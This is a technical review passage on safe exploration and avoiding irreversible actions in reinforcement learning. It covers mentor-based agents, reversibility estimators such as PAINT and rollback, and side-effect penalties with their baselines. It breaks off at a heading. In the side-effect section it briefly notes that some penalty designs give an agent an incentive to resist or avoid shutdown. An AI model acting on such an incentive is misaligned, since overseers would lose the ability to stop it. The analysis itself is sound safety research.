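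The proof shows that such an agent must try every plan infinitely often in a recurring situation. Suppose it tried some plan a hundred times and then gave up on it. Another computable environment would have produced the same observations but would give maximum reward forever after the 101st attempt. In that environment, the agent would keep missing the best attainable value, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. The proof for weakly optimal agents is similar, but requires the situation to recur in a positive share of steps.

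The theorem doesn't predict destruction in every case, because destruction also counts as inaccessible if engineers have made it impossible. Cohen and colleagues accept that this would hardly incapacitate a chess program, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. The result also depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment. A designer who rules out environments where a jackpot suddenly appears after the 101st attempt removes the step in the argument that forces the agent to keep trying.

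A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward may stop exploring. In one example, a familiar action gives 0.5 per step. An alternative gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 per step afterwards, but the agent's prior probability that this date never comes is 1/2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and values scaled to a reward per step, trying the alternative once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed trial at step 100, trying again would have an expected value below 0.46, so the agent stays with the familiar action and its 0.5. By no longer exploring, the agent gives up the guarantee of eventually finding the best policy but avoids the risk that exploring carries.

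Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either lets the mentor act or takes the action that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from watching. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring tends to zero. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

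Mentee's test environment was a 10 by 10 grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap, which gives a reward of −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

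Exploration with a mentor is only as safe as the mentor, and Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. If it does, its guarantee compares it with a mentor placed in the same trap.

### Prior knowledge and recoverable environments

One way to avoid the two-door problem is to give the agent the missing knowledge in advance. Plaut and colleagues describe work in which the agent already knows exactly which actions would cause a catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes another set of assumptions, in which the agent knows a strictly safe policy, observes the safety cost of its actions, and gets periodic resets. These assumptions can be reasonable for a machine with a few well-understood hazards. Kosoy notes that people already have the relevant knowledge for any task they can do themselves, but that much of it is intuitive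 and hard to write down.

Another approach is to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter, 2016) gives a version of this assumption for environments without a finite graph. It compares an agent that always follows the optimal policy with one that follows the worst policy for a time and then switches to the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from the switch onward tends to zero as the switch comes later. In a recoverable environment, an asymptotically optimal agent has sublinear regret if the discounting meets certain conditions.

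An exit alone doesn't satisfy this definition. In the graph of H and W, multiplying each discounted return by 1 − γ gives a value per step, which is 3 for an agent at W and 3 − 2(1 − γ) for one at H. With γ fixed at 0.9, the gap is 0.2 no matter when the agent switches. It disappears only if the agent becomes more farsighted over time, so that the lost step matters less and less. In the full example, becoming more farsighted doesn't help an agent in S, which gets 2 per step while an agent at R2 gets 5.

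Designers can sometimes ensure that an agent's mistakes can be undone while it learns. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice helicopter pilot who stays low enough to land safely if the engine is shut down. Cohen and colleagues compare this stage of learning to childhood, when parents try to make sure that a child may break an arm but not a neck. The agent still needs to learn enough in the protected setting to recognise what would be fatal outside it.

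### Kosoy's delegating agent

A helper can wait to supply knowledge until the agent needs it. In Kosoy's model, the agent can act directly or delegate one action to an advisor and observe the advisor's choice. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing how the environment might work and how the advisor might behave in it.

The advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best attainable long-run value and that, in every state, it has a probability above ε of taking some long-run optimal action. In the five-state example, an advisor at H may stay, go to W or enter the back room, but it may never go to S. An advisor that picks each of these three permitted moves with equal probability meets the requirement at H for any ε below 1/3. An advisor that never enters the back room fails the requirement, because R1 is the long-run optimal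 move from H.

The agent works as follows.

1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs and adopt a policy that is optimal under it.
2. Before each action, check all the remaining hypotheses. If the advisor might take that action under every one of them, take it. If any hypothesis rules it out, delegate.
3. After each step, update the beliefs and discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

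In the two-door example, an agent that draws the hypothesis "left is good" wants to open the left door. Under the other hypothesis, a sane advisor would never open it, so the agent delegates and the advisor opens the good door.

As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, the agent only takes actions itself that the real advisor might take, so these actions can't lead into a trap. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1). Each time the agent delegates, it gains on average at least order ηε of information. Its initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

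When η and the interval length vary suitably with γ, Kosoy's bound on regret per step shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4). If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the agent looks 100 times further ahead, the bound falls to about a third of its previous value, and the typical number of delegations roughly triples. The agent approaches optimal performance even if the advisor is mediocre.

But the bound contains a factor of N^(3/2). With just ten hypotheses, it is uninformative unless 1 − γ is below about one in a million, even before counting its other factors. The advisor must also avoid every trap, which is a lot to expect of a person in an unfamiliar environment.

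### Learning from a mentor in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, described by points in an n-dimensional space, so the agent may never see the same state twice. They define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when each runs separately from the same start. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the regret after T steps is T − 1, so regret includes the reward the agent keeps losing because of an earlier mistake.

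Their main assumption, local generalisation, is that advice carries over to similar states. If the agent in state s copies what the mentor would do in state s′, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under the mentor's own choice in s by at most L times the distance between s and s′. The mentor's policy must also come from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. They measure this by d, the class's VC or Littlestone dimension. If they use the VC dimension, the states the agent meets must also not be too concentrated.

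At each step, a default learner predicts what the mentor would do. The agent follows the prediction if it has already asked for help in a state within distance ε of the current one and the mentor took the predicted action there. Otherwise it asks for help and copies the mentor's action. It also asks at random about k times during the run to train the default learner. It never needs to observe a reward.

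The proof balances these two kinds of request. With k random requests, the default learner makes at most about (T/k)·d log T wrong predictions. The agent acts on wrong predictions only in familiar states, where each error changes what happens next by at most Lε in probability. Setting k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) makes these changes total about L·T^(−1/(2n+2))·d log T, which tends to zero as T grows. The agent loses at most 1 per step by ending up in worse states than the mentor, so its regret over T steps is at most about T times that total. This is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to a logarithm, so the regret grows more slowly than T.

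Plaut and colleagues split regret into the agent's loss from being in worse states than the mentor and its loss from choosing worse actions in the states it visits. They separate the two using the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states. The number of requests is also of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), partly because the agent needs enough answers to cover the space with regions of radius ε.

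So the agent gradually stops needing help, but in high dimensions this takes an extremely long time. If we ignore constants and logarithms, requests fall to one step in ten after 10,000 steps in one dimension, and after 10²² steps in ten. An earlier result by Ortner and Ryabko, for infinite-state environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes, has the same exponent, which suggests that the slow rate comes mainly from the number of dimensions and not from irreversibility. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs perfect measurements of how similar two states are, and detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is an unsolved problem.

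The three guarantees ask different things of the helper and promise different things in return.

| | Environment | What the helper must do | What the agent achieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues | Any computable environment | Follow a policy that the agent considers possible | Eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position |
| Kosoy | Finitely many states and hypotheses | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | Regret per step against the optimal policy tends to zero as γ approaches 1 |
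| Plaut and colleagues | Infinitely many states, with local generalisation | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Regret per step against the mentor tends to zero as the run gets longer |

If the mentor in the five-state example goes to S, an agent that follows it there has no regret under Plaut and colleagues' definition. Kosoy's assumptions rule that mentor out.

### Choosing a route

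If the agent can get back from every state it might enter, the designer should compare the diameter with the length of the run. When the operator restarts the machine after 1,000 steps on average, the agent loses about 3,000 in reward each time it falls into S. That loss is tolerable in a run of ten million steps, so an ordinary exploration algorithm is reasonable. In a run of 500 steps, the agent will probably never get out, so the designer should treat S as a trap.

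A return constraint works well when an environment has traps but no one-way move is worth making, and it needs no helper during the run. The Mars rover is an example, since it would find little in a crater it can't leave that it couldn't find elsewhere. The designer has to set δ by weighing the loss of the rover against the value of what it would learn.

When a one-way move may be valuable, the agent needs prior knowledge or a helper. Suppose again that the doors to S and the back room look alike. At γ = 0.9, crossing to R2 is worth 41.5 and shutting down is worth 19. If the agent's favoured door has probability p of being the right one, with p at least one half, opening it is worth 19 + 22.5p. A reliable answer beforehand about which door is which is therefore worth 22.5(1 − p), or 2.25 when the agent is 90 per cent sure. At γ = 0.99, the same answer is worth about 29, because the agent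 gives more weight to the later losses from a permanent mistake.

Kosoy's method suits an advisor who reliably avoids disaster but is otherwise unremarkable, in an environment small enough to list the possibilities. Plaut and colleagues' approach suits a mentor who already performs well enough to copy, in an environment where states rarely repeat but similar states call for similar actions.

If nobody can answer and the agent doesn't know which door is which, opening one at random is worth 30.25 at γ = 0.9, while settling at W is worth 28. An agent that maximises expected reward would open a door. A designer who can't accept an even chance of permanent shutdown has to forbid both doors, which limits the agent to 3 per step.

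## Estimating which actions can be undone

The components of a graph show which moves an agent can undo. A robot that sees the world through a camera has no such graph and may never see the same image twice, so its designers have to estimate from experience which moves it can undo. They can use the estimate to keep the robot out of dead ends, to decide when it should call for help, or to penalise it for losing access to states.

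### Learning without resets

Reinforcement learning experiments usually hide this problem, because software returns the agent to a starting state every 100 to 1,000 steps. Sharma and colleagues treat these resets as part of the environment. At each step, the agent returns to a starting state with probability ε, whatever action it takes. This makes it possible to reach a starting state from every other state, so no state is a dead end. If a person can reset a robot only every few hours or days, ε is between about one in 100,000 and one in a million.

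They tested the effect of rarer resets by training a standard algorithm on a simulated running cheetah and a swimming fish, with resets every 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Performance fell sharply as resets became rarer, even for the cheetah, which runs on an endless plane and never needs to go back. The cheetah's problem came from the learning rule, which estimates each state's value from the estimate for the next state, forming a chain that grows longer as resets become rarer. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps solved the problem. That didn't help the fish, which has to reach a target and then move away from it before it can practise again.

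The table shows final scores on three robot tasks, where 1 is the best possible. "Rare" means a reset every 100,000 to 400,000 steps.

| Training | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare resets, ordinary learning | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare resets, alternately doing and undoing the task | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ordinary learner scored 0 even though the robot can always reopen the door. So the graph must contain a way back, and the agent must also learn to take it. It may have little reason to do so, because once it reaches the goal it can collect reward by staying there, just as an agent in the five-state example can stay at W.

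Agents without frequent resets also drifted away from the useful states. In the mug task, the gripper ended up in the corners of the table. The drift had one benefit, because it let these agents practise from more places. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from random positions, the agent trained with frequent resets lost 37 per cent of its performance, and the agent that alternated lost 14 per cent.

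### A policy for going back

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return to the start. The reset policy has its own reward for being in or near a starting state, and they use its value estimates to measure reversibility.

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's value function estimates how well the agent could return after taking it.
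3. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the reset policy takes over.
4. If the reset policy fails to get back in N successive attempts, the agent asks for a manual reset.

When the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the estimate in step 2 is the probability of getting back. But in most of the experiments the reward was up to 1 per step, with γ = 0.99, so the highest possible value was 100, and the usual threshold was 10. If the agent earns nothing on the way back and 1 per step afterwards, a guaranteed return in k steps has a value of 100 × 0.99ᵏ, which stays above 10 for up to 229 steps. A one-in-ten chance of returning immediately also has a value of 10, so the threshold doesn't separate a long way back from an unlikely one. Raising it to 80 would rule out even a guaranteed return that takes more than 22 steps.

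In a small grid with absorbing states, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without slowing learning. In a task where an arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, the method matched ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended with a higher reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

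The estimate depends on what the current reset policy can do. Early in training that policy can return from very few places, so the estimate rules out many harmless moves, and it allows more as the policy improves. The opposite error occurs in unfamiliar states, where a neural network may wrongly give a high value. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train several networks, usually 20, and compare their estimates. With a single network, the puck-pushing agent failed to learn and still needed many resets. Even with 20, the agent can't learn that a state is dangerous until it has got stuck there or somewhere similar.

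The method also assumes that the agent can return from at least one of the states with the highest reward. This assumption fails in the five-state example, where the highest reward is at R2. The agent would therefore give up the back room, as it does under any rule that requires a way back.

### Which state comes first

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, use the order of events to estimate whether an action can be undone, so nobody has to label anything and the agent doesn't have to practise returning to earlier states. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a glass that falls from a table and shatters. The intact glass comes before the broken one in every recording. A rubber ball bounces back up, so it is seen on the floor before it is seen at table height about as often as after.

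The method samples pairs of observations that lie within a fixed number of steps of each other, shuffles each pair, and trains a network to predict which came first. If the predicted probability that observation A came before observation B is above a threshold, the method treats the move from A to B as irreversible.

An agent's habits can produce the same pattern as a dead end. Suppose the agent in the five-state example always starts at H, goes to W and stays there. H comes before W in every pair, just as H would come before S in the records of an agent that shuts down. If the agent leaves W with a probability of 1 per cent per step and then goes straight back, H still comes first in about 96 per cent of the pairs in runs of ten states. If it chooses between H and W at random at each step, the figure drops to 60 per cent. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) make this objection in *Learning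 to Undo*, and add that a fixed window misses returns that take longer than the window. Ferret shows a position in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, where undoing one push takes 17 actions, so a shorter window could not contain the reverse order.

With exact records of distinct states, the only possible error is to label a reversible action irreversible. If the agent can't get from B back to A, no uninterrupted run contains B before A. A network can also label an irreversible action reversible when it treats different states as alike, which it has to do to some extent in any large environment.

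Grinsztajn and colleagues use the prediction either to penalize moves that look irreversible by a fixed amount or to reject those moves and choose again. On a pole-balancing task, rejecting such moves kept even a random policy going for the maximum of 50,000 steps once they had chosen a suitable threshold for rejection. Standard learning agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000 steps.

A filter can be too strict in Sokoban. Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one irreversible push, for example because a target is next to a wall. Even a perfectly accurate filter would make those levels unsolvable, because it would block every irreversible push. An agent with the penalty solved virtually all levels, so it still made irreversible pushes when they were worth the penalty.

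### The point of no return

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a method that uses a person's labels of which states are reversible but needs very few of them. PAINT counts a state as reversible if the state is in the same component as the starting states. An agent that leaves this component can't return without help, so in every run between resets, any irreversible states come after all the reversible ones. The labels are therefore needed only to find where the irreversible states begin.

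Binary search finds the first irreversible state quickly. In a run of 1,000 steps from a reversible start, that state could be any of the 1,000 later ones, or there could be none, which makes 1,001 possibilities. Asking whether a particular state is reversible roughly halves them, so ten questions are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If the first irreversible state came at step 613, the questions would cover steps 500, 750, 625, 562, 593, 609, 617, 613, 611 and 612, in that order. Labelling every state would take 1,000 questions. A run of 100,000 steps needs 17 questions with binary search.

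PAINT uses the labels as follows.

1. Train a classifier to estimate whether a state is reversible.
2. Replace the reward beyond the point of no return with R_min − ε, where R_min is the lowest reward in the environment and ε is a small margin. Being stuck is then worth (R_min − ε)/(1 − γ), which is less than any reversible behaviour could yield.
3. Ask for help when the classifier's estimate falls below 0.5. The agent first takes some random actions, to collect more examples of what being stuck looks like.
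4. When the person arrives to reset the environment, have them label the latest run too.

The person labels states and doesn't need to know how to do the task, unlike a mentor whose actions the agent copies. In a maze with trenches, Xie and colleagues needed about 3,260 labels to cover 200,000 states. A variant that requested labels only when the classifier's prediction was uncertain needed fewer than 100. On versions of the mug and peg tasks with irreversible states, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one every 25,000 steps. The learned reset policy and order prediction both needed many more resets. The comparison isn't entirely even, because PAINT also used 1,000 to 2,100 labels on these tasks, and the other two used none.

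The penalty applies to every exit from the starting component, including good ones. In the five-state example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, PAINT would assign a value of −1 to both the move to S and the move to R1, so the agent would again stay out of the back room. Xie and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the optimal policy never leaves the starting component.

They also bound the loss from classifier errors. If the estimate is within δ of the truth in every state, the agent loses at most 2δ(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the highest reward. With rewards between 0 and 5 and δ = 0.01, and ignoring ε, the bound is 10 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is 1,000, which exceeds the highest possible return of 500, so the bound gives a farsighted agent no useful guarantee.

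### Taking a move back

All these methods try to predict an irreversible move before the agent makes it, or to detect it afterwards. Sorstkins and colleagues add an operation that restores the previous state. Their agent uses tabular Q-learning and, for each action in each state, keeps a running estimate Φ of how often it gets back to that state within K steps. It deducts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where λ sets the size of the penalty. If the new reward plus the discounted value of the next state is at most T times the action's current value, the agent restores the previous state.

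They tested this on two small grid worlds for 100,000 episodes each. In CliffWalking, each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off a cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. In Taxi, each step gives −1, an illegal pick-up or drop-off gives −10, and a delivery gives 20. The figures are averages per episode over all of training.

| Agent | CliffWalking: reward | Falls | Taxi: reward | Illegal actions |
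| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.21 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Penalty based on Φ only | −427.5 | 2.38 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

Rollback accounts for the whole improvement. Without it, the reversibility penalty made both agents slightly worse than ordinary Q-learning, and adding the penalty to rollback lowered the reward a little. Sorstkins and colleagues explain that the penalty treats harmless loops and repeated states as hazards. Their "precedence" measure, Φ, counts returns within two steps rather than using a trained order predictor, so the result doesn't show that order prediction is harmful.

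The gains from rollback are weaker evidence of learning than they appear. In Taxi, the full method rolled back 111.5 moves per episode, about the number of illegal actions that ordinary Q-learning took. So the agent apparently kept attempting illegal actions at the same rate, and rollback cancelled them. The published averages are also consistent only if a cancelled move carries no penalty, not even the usual −1. If each had carried the −10 penalty for an illegal action, the average reward would have been about −1,682, slightly worse than without rollback.

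Neither the cliff world nor the taxi world tests recovery from a dead end. An agent that falls off the cliff can try again from the start, and an illegal action leaves the taxi where it was.

The trigger also depends on the zero point of the reward. With T = 3 and an action value of −10, the agent goes back if the outcome is −30 or worse. With an action value of +10, it would go back if the outcome is 30 or less, even when that is better than expected. Adding a constant to every reward could therefore make the agent undo nearly everything.

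A rollback changes the graph by adding return arrows. If the agent in the five-state example could always take back a move to S or R1, no single mistake at H would be permanent. But a one-step rollback works only immediately after the move. An agent that has gone from H to R1 and on to R2 can go back only to R1, and a second rollback would return it to R2. The agent also has to recognise the mistake at once. S gives 2 per step and H gives 1, so a new agent would see no reason to undo a move to S. R1 gives 0, so the agent might undo a move to R1 even though it is on the route to the best state.

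Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that restoring a previous state is easy in a simulated grid but can be hard in a real system. A designer who relies on rollback should check which parts of the environment it restores, because irreversible changes to any other part remain irreversible.

### Checking an estimator

An estimator can mislabel an irreversible move as reversible or a reversible move as irreversible, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. About 1 per cent of actions in Sokoban are irreversible, so an estimator that labels every action reversible is about 99 per cent accurate. If an estimator caught 95 per cent of the irreversible actions and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, only about 16 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

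Xie and colleagues tested both errors in their maze by corrupting labels with 20 per cent probability. To limit the damage, they took a majority vote over ten neighbouring states. The agent succeeded 60 per cent of the time when some trench states were labelled reversible, and 80 per cent when some states near the trenches were labelled irreversible. Binary search can spread one wrong answer over many states. For example, if the agent got stuck at step 200 and the person calls step 500 reversible, about 300 irreversible states are labelled reversible.

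The total loss from each error depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the back room in the five-state example is closed. If a filter wrongly blocks the move to W, the agent stays at H and loses 2 per step. If the filter wrongly allows S and the agent goes there, it loses only 1 per step, but for the rest of the run. If a designer lifts the false ban after 1,000 steps, the agent has lost 2,000. If the agent shuts down early in a run of 100,000 steps, it loses almost 100,000.

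A strict filter can keep blocking a reversible move by mistake, because an agent that never makes the move collects no evidence that it could have come back. Penalizing the move instead leaves some chance that the agent will try it. A designer can also test a sample of blocked moves in a simulator, or with an operator ready to reset the machine.

The test data should come from a different policy than the training data, so that the first agent's habits aren't mistaken for properties of the environment. They should also include known reversals that take longer than the estimator's window. Moves labelled safe can be tested directly by making the move and trying to return. A failed attempt may only mean that the reset policy is poor, so it should be checked before the label is counted as wrong.

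The number of tests needed depends on how many moves labelled "safe" the agent will make. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one of these labels in 1,000 is false, a tester needs to check about 3,000 randomly chosen moves with the label and find no errors. If one label in 1,000 is false, an agent that makes 1,000 different moves labelled "safe" still has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one that it can't undo.

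## Penalising the loss of reachable states

Some irreversible moves lose an agent much more than others. Breaking a vase and burning down a house are both irreversible, but burning down the house does far more damage. A side-effect penalty deducts reward for changing the environment, and several versions measure the change by the states or goals that the agent can no longer reach. The agent can still make an irreversible move if the reward it gains exceeds the deduction, whereas a rule that requires a way back would forbid the move. The designer has to choose which state to compare with the current one and how to measure the difference. Both choices also affect whether the agent resists shutdown.

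### Why keep options open

Options are worth keeping when someone may later learn something that changes what the agent should do. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing natural areas. If development is irreversible and people will know more about its costs later, comparing average costs and benefits favours developing too soon.

Suppose that R2 in the five-state example gives a reward of either 10 on every step or 0 on every step, with equal probability. The average is still 5, so at γ = 0.9 crossing immediately is worth 41.5 and settling at W is worth 28. But if the agent will learn R2's reward after one step, it can wait at H and then either cross or go to W. Waiting is worth 50.5 on average, 9 more than crossing immediately. If the agent instead has a fixed chance of learning the reward at each step, it should wait at W when that chance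 is above about 15 per cent and otherwise cross immediately.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because they can prevent future tasks. For example, someone may later want to put flowers in a vase that the agent has broken. They therefore reward the agent for remaining able to reach a randomly drawn state, which represents a possible future task. A state n steps away contributes γⁿ to this reward, where γ is the discount factor, and a state the agent can't reach contributes nothing.

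A related result covers an agent whose designers reveal its true goal only later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, assume that this happens with probability p at each step. They prove that until then the agent should act as if its reward in state s were

(1 − p) · (average reward in s) + p · (average best value attainable from s),

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Both averages are over the goals the designers might reveal. The second term measures options in much the same way as POWER, and it matters more when the designers are likely to reveal the goal soon.

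A changeable goal doesn't always make an agent more careful. Mayer (2024), in *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, studied a robot helping a person in environments with two or four nodes, where an irreversible action removed a connection. The robot rarely took irreversible actions when the person acted optimally, but when the person acted randomly or only approximately optimally, it took more of them as the goal moved more often.

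### Baselines and deviation measures

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early list of research problems in the field, already named the choice of baseline as a difficulty for such penalties in 2016. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices. At each step the agent receives

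r − β · d(x; b),

where r is the task reward, x is the state the agent has just entered, b is the baseline state, d is the deviation between them and β is the penalty weight. They compare these baselines:

- The starting state is where the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. This baseline comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*.

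The deviation measures use a reachability function R(x; y), the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y. The discount factor γᵣ applies only to reachability. When γᵣ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever getting from x to y, so R is either 0 or 1 in a deterministic environment.

| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Unreachability | 1 − R(x; b) |
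| Relative reachability | Average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0) |
| Attainable utility | Average over a set of reward functions of \|V(b) − V(x)\|, where V is the best attainable return |

In these forms, relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility counts gains as well. A designer can use either rule with either measure.

The table shows what undiscounted reachability gives for the five-state example, with H as the baseline.

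| Move from H | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To W | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| To R1 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| To S | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Unreachability gives the agent no reason to prefer the back room to shutdown. Relative reachability penalises the back room less than shutdown because the agent can still reach one more state. Neither measure depends on the states' values, so both penalise entering the back room even though it contains the best state.

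The baseline determines how often the agent incurs the penalty. At γ = 0.9, crossing to R2 is worth 13.5 more than settling at W. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.6β at every step after it enters R1. These penalties add up to 6β, so a weight β above 2.25 is enough to stop the agent from crossing. With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the 0.6β penalty only once, because its move to R2 is compared with staying at R1, so the weight has to exceed 22.5 to stop it.

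This gap grows with γ. At γ = 0.99, the thresholds are about 3.2 and 322. An agent that maximises average reward ignores any stepwise penalty for crossing, however large, because it incurs the penalty only once. With the stepwise baseline, a penalty weight that deters a shortsighted agent from crossing can therefore fail to deter a farsighted one.

### Interference, offsetting and magnitude

Krakovna and colleagues built or borrowed small grid environments to test for bad incentives that a penalty can create or fail to remove.

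In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a goal square, which takes the same time whether or not it removes the dish from the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability penalises the agent if the person eats the dish. The agent therefore takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. "Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" calls this behaviour interference.

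In the Vase environment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase deviates from the inaction baseline, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty for it. So after collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt, a behaviour called offsetting.

In the Box environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it is stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either push, because it ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability is therefore 1 in both cases, so the agent takes the shorter route. Relative reachability penalises the push into the corner more because it rules out many more future positions.

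| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted | Fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted and counting losses | Pass |
| Inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Fail, or unreliable if counting losses | Pass |
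| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Discounting matters in the Vase environment because it penalises moves that the agent can undo. In the five-state example with γᵣ = 0.9, moving from H to W incurs a penalty of about 0.07, since most other states are one step further away from W. Without discounting, taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty, because the agent could put it back, so there is nothing to offset.

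An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box. So only Box shows a penalty preventing harm, and the other two mostly show whether a penalty causes harm of its own. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β separately for each penalty and environment, using a measure of true performance that the agent couldn't see. A designer who had that measure could put it directly in the reward.

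The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will later break it, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent isn't penalised. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two projections, called inaction rollouts. In one, the agent does nothing from now on. In the other, it also did nothing at the last step.

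Rollouts still miss some cases. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. It would close the door under the inaction baseline, which still compares the outcome with a house where nobody opened the door. For this reason they recommended the inaction baseline in 2020, after favouring the stepwise baseline in 2018.

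That brings back offsetting, which is good for the door but bad for the vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the task reward in every state where the task is complete, so that the agent loses reward if it undoes the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, regard offsetting as still unsolved. They object that some tasks have no distinct finished state, and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may lead the agent to ignore other side effects. An agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing also has a new reason to avoid shutdown.

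Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper also gives a formal test for interference. An auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if, with the task reward removed, some policy collects more of it than the default policy does. Suppose the environment moves permanently from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it. If both states are equally likely to be the goal of a future task, the agent gains by preventing the change at any positive γ. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues introduce an imaginary reference agent that did nothing during the current task. A future task that takes the agent n steps and the reference agent m steps now contributes γ raised to the larger of n and m, so the agent is not rewarded for options it wouldn't have had by default. They prove that this eliminates interference in deterministic environments, where it creates the same incentives as relative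 reachability.

Chance makes it harder to say what would have happened by default. Suppose a person walking into a room knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, but it also shouldn't break the vase in the other 90 per cent. The right baseline is what the person would have done on this occasion, which a simulator can replay but a real robot can't observe.

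In tests on a box-pushing puzzle with three boxes, an agent with no auxiliary reward and an agent rewarded for being able to return to the start each caused three side effects per episode. Collecting a coin made the start unreachable, so the second agent then had no auxiliary reward left to lose. The exact future-task method ran out of memory on this puzzle, but an agent using a neural-network approximation of it caused about one side effect per episode.

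### Attainable utility preservation

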